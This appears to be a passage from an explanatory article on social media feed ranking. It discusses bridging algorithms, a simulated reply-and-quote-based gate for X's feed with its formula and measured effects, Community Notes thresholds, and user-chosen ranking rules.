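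The researchers decided that a feed should represent a network's users more evenly, which is a judgment about what is good, although William Brady, who led the study, told Kellogg Insight that "we're not making any claims about what is good or bad". Prolific users lose some of their audience in such a feed, including any who post often because they know a lot. The researchers measured the gain in enjoyment against the engagement-ranked feed. A chronological feed is simpler and also reduced contentious content, so a platform would need to know how much the new design adds.

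A feed with less emotional political content can also mislead people. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports experiments on a simulated social network. Ranking posts by engagement made people overestimate how often others posted moral and emotional political content that favored their own side. A bridging algorithm reduced this content, but people then underestimated how common some of it was.

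### A gate based on replies and quotes

The stricter rule that Li and Gao simulated for X's feed keeps engagement but requires a particular kind of it. Their gate multiplies a post's usual score *S* by a number between 0 and 1:

$$S'=\frac{S}{1+e^{-(S_{\text{slow}}-\theta)/c}}$$

$S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and *c* sets how gradually the gate opens. A post at the threshold loses half its score, and one far above it loses almost nothing.

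Li and Gao chose thoughtful response as the value to favor, although a platform would set the threshold. They found no loss of engagement, in addition to the modest drop in low-credibility exposure already described. With a threshold of 1, the top tenth of posts remained the same, and expected engagement per view rose by 17%. These figures come from the simulated ranking model's predictions, and the gate favors posts for which that model predicts more engagement, so a test with real users could turn out differently.

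The gate also lowers the scores of many reliable posts. It cut scores by more than half for 63% of posts linking to low-credibility sites and 47% of posts linking to mainstream news. It would lower the score of a useful weather warning that people repost without comment, but let through an insult that starts an argument.

The gate also doesn't detect false claims. A language model rated the claims in 400 of the tweets, and the gate demoted those it rated misleading slightly less than the others. The researchers found the same weakness when they used Community Notes to identify misleading tweets. Adding a small penalty from a text classifier made the gate demote misleading tweets more while preserving most of its original effect. This result fits the researchers' explanation that predicted engagement contains little information about truth. A rule meant to favor accuracy needs some input that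 contains such information, but this classifier was only a proof of concept because it had just 400 examples to learn from.

### Who chooses the rule

X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and its data so that anyone can audit them. Notes appear or not based on users' ratings, but the company decides how to count those ratings. Wojcik and colleagues explain that they preferred missing some good notes to showing bad ones, partly because bad notes could damage Twitter's reputation. With a threshold of 0.20 instead of 0.40, the partisan favorite in the example would appear on X. The company also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit, and its own AI writer competes under those limits.

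Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes an experiment that gave users of Facebook, X and Reddit different feeds. These included one that added news from ideologically diverse sources, one that favored posts both parties would approve of, and one that replaced political posts with examples challenging stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. All three depend on someone's view of what people ought to see, and other designers would choose differently.

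Users could make more of these choices themselves. Ranking by stated preference gives them some control, though in Milli and colleagues' audit it mostly removed posts from the other political side. Switches that hide AI content let users reject the whole category, and Bluesky's custom feeds go further by letting them choose the ranking rule. Personal choice works less well for corrections, because people who believe a false claim could choose a rule that hides the notes disputing it.
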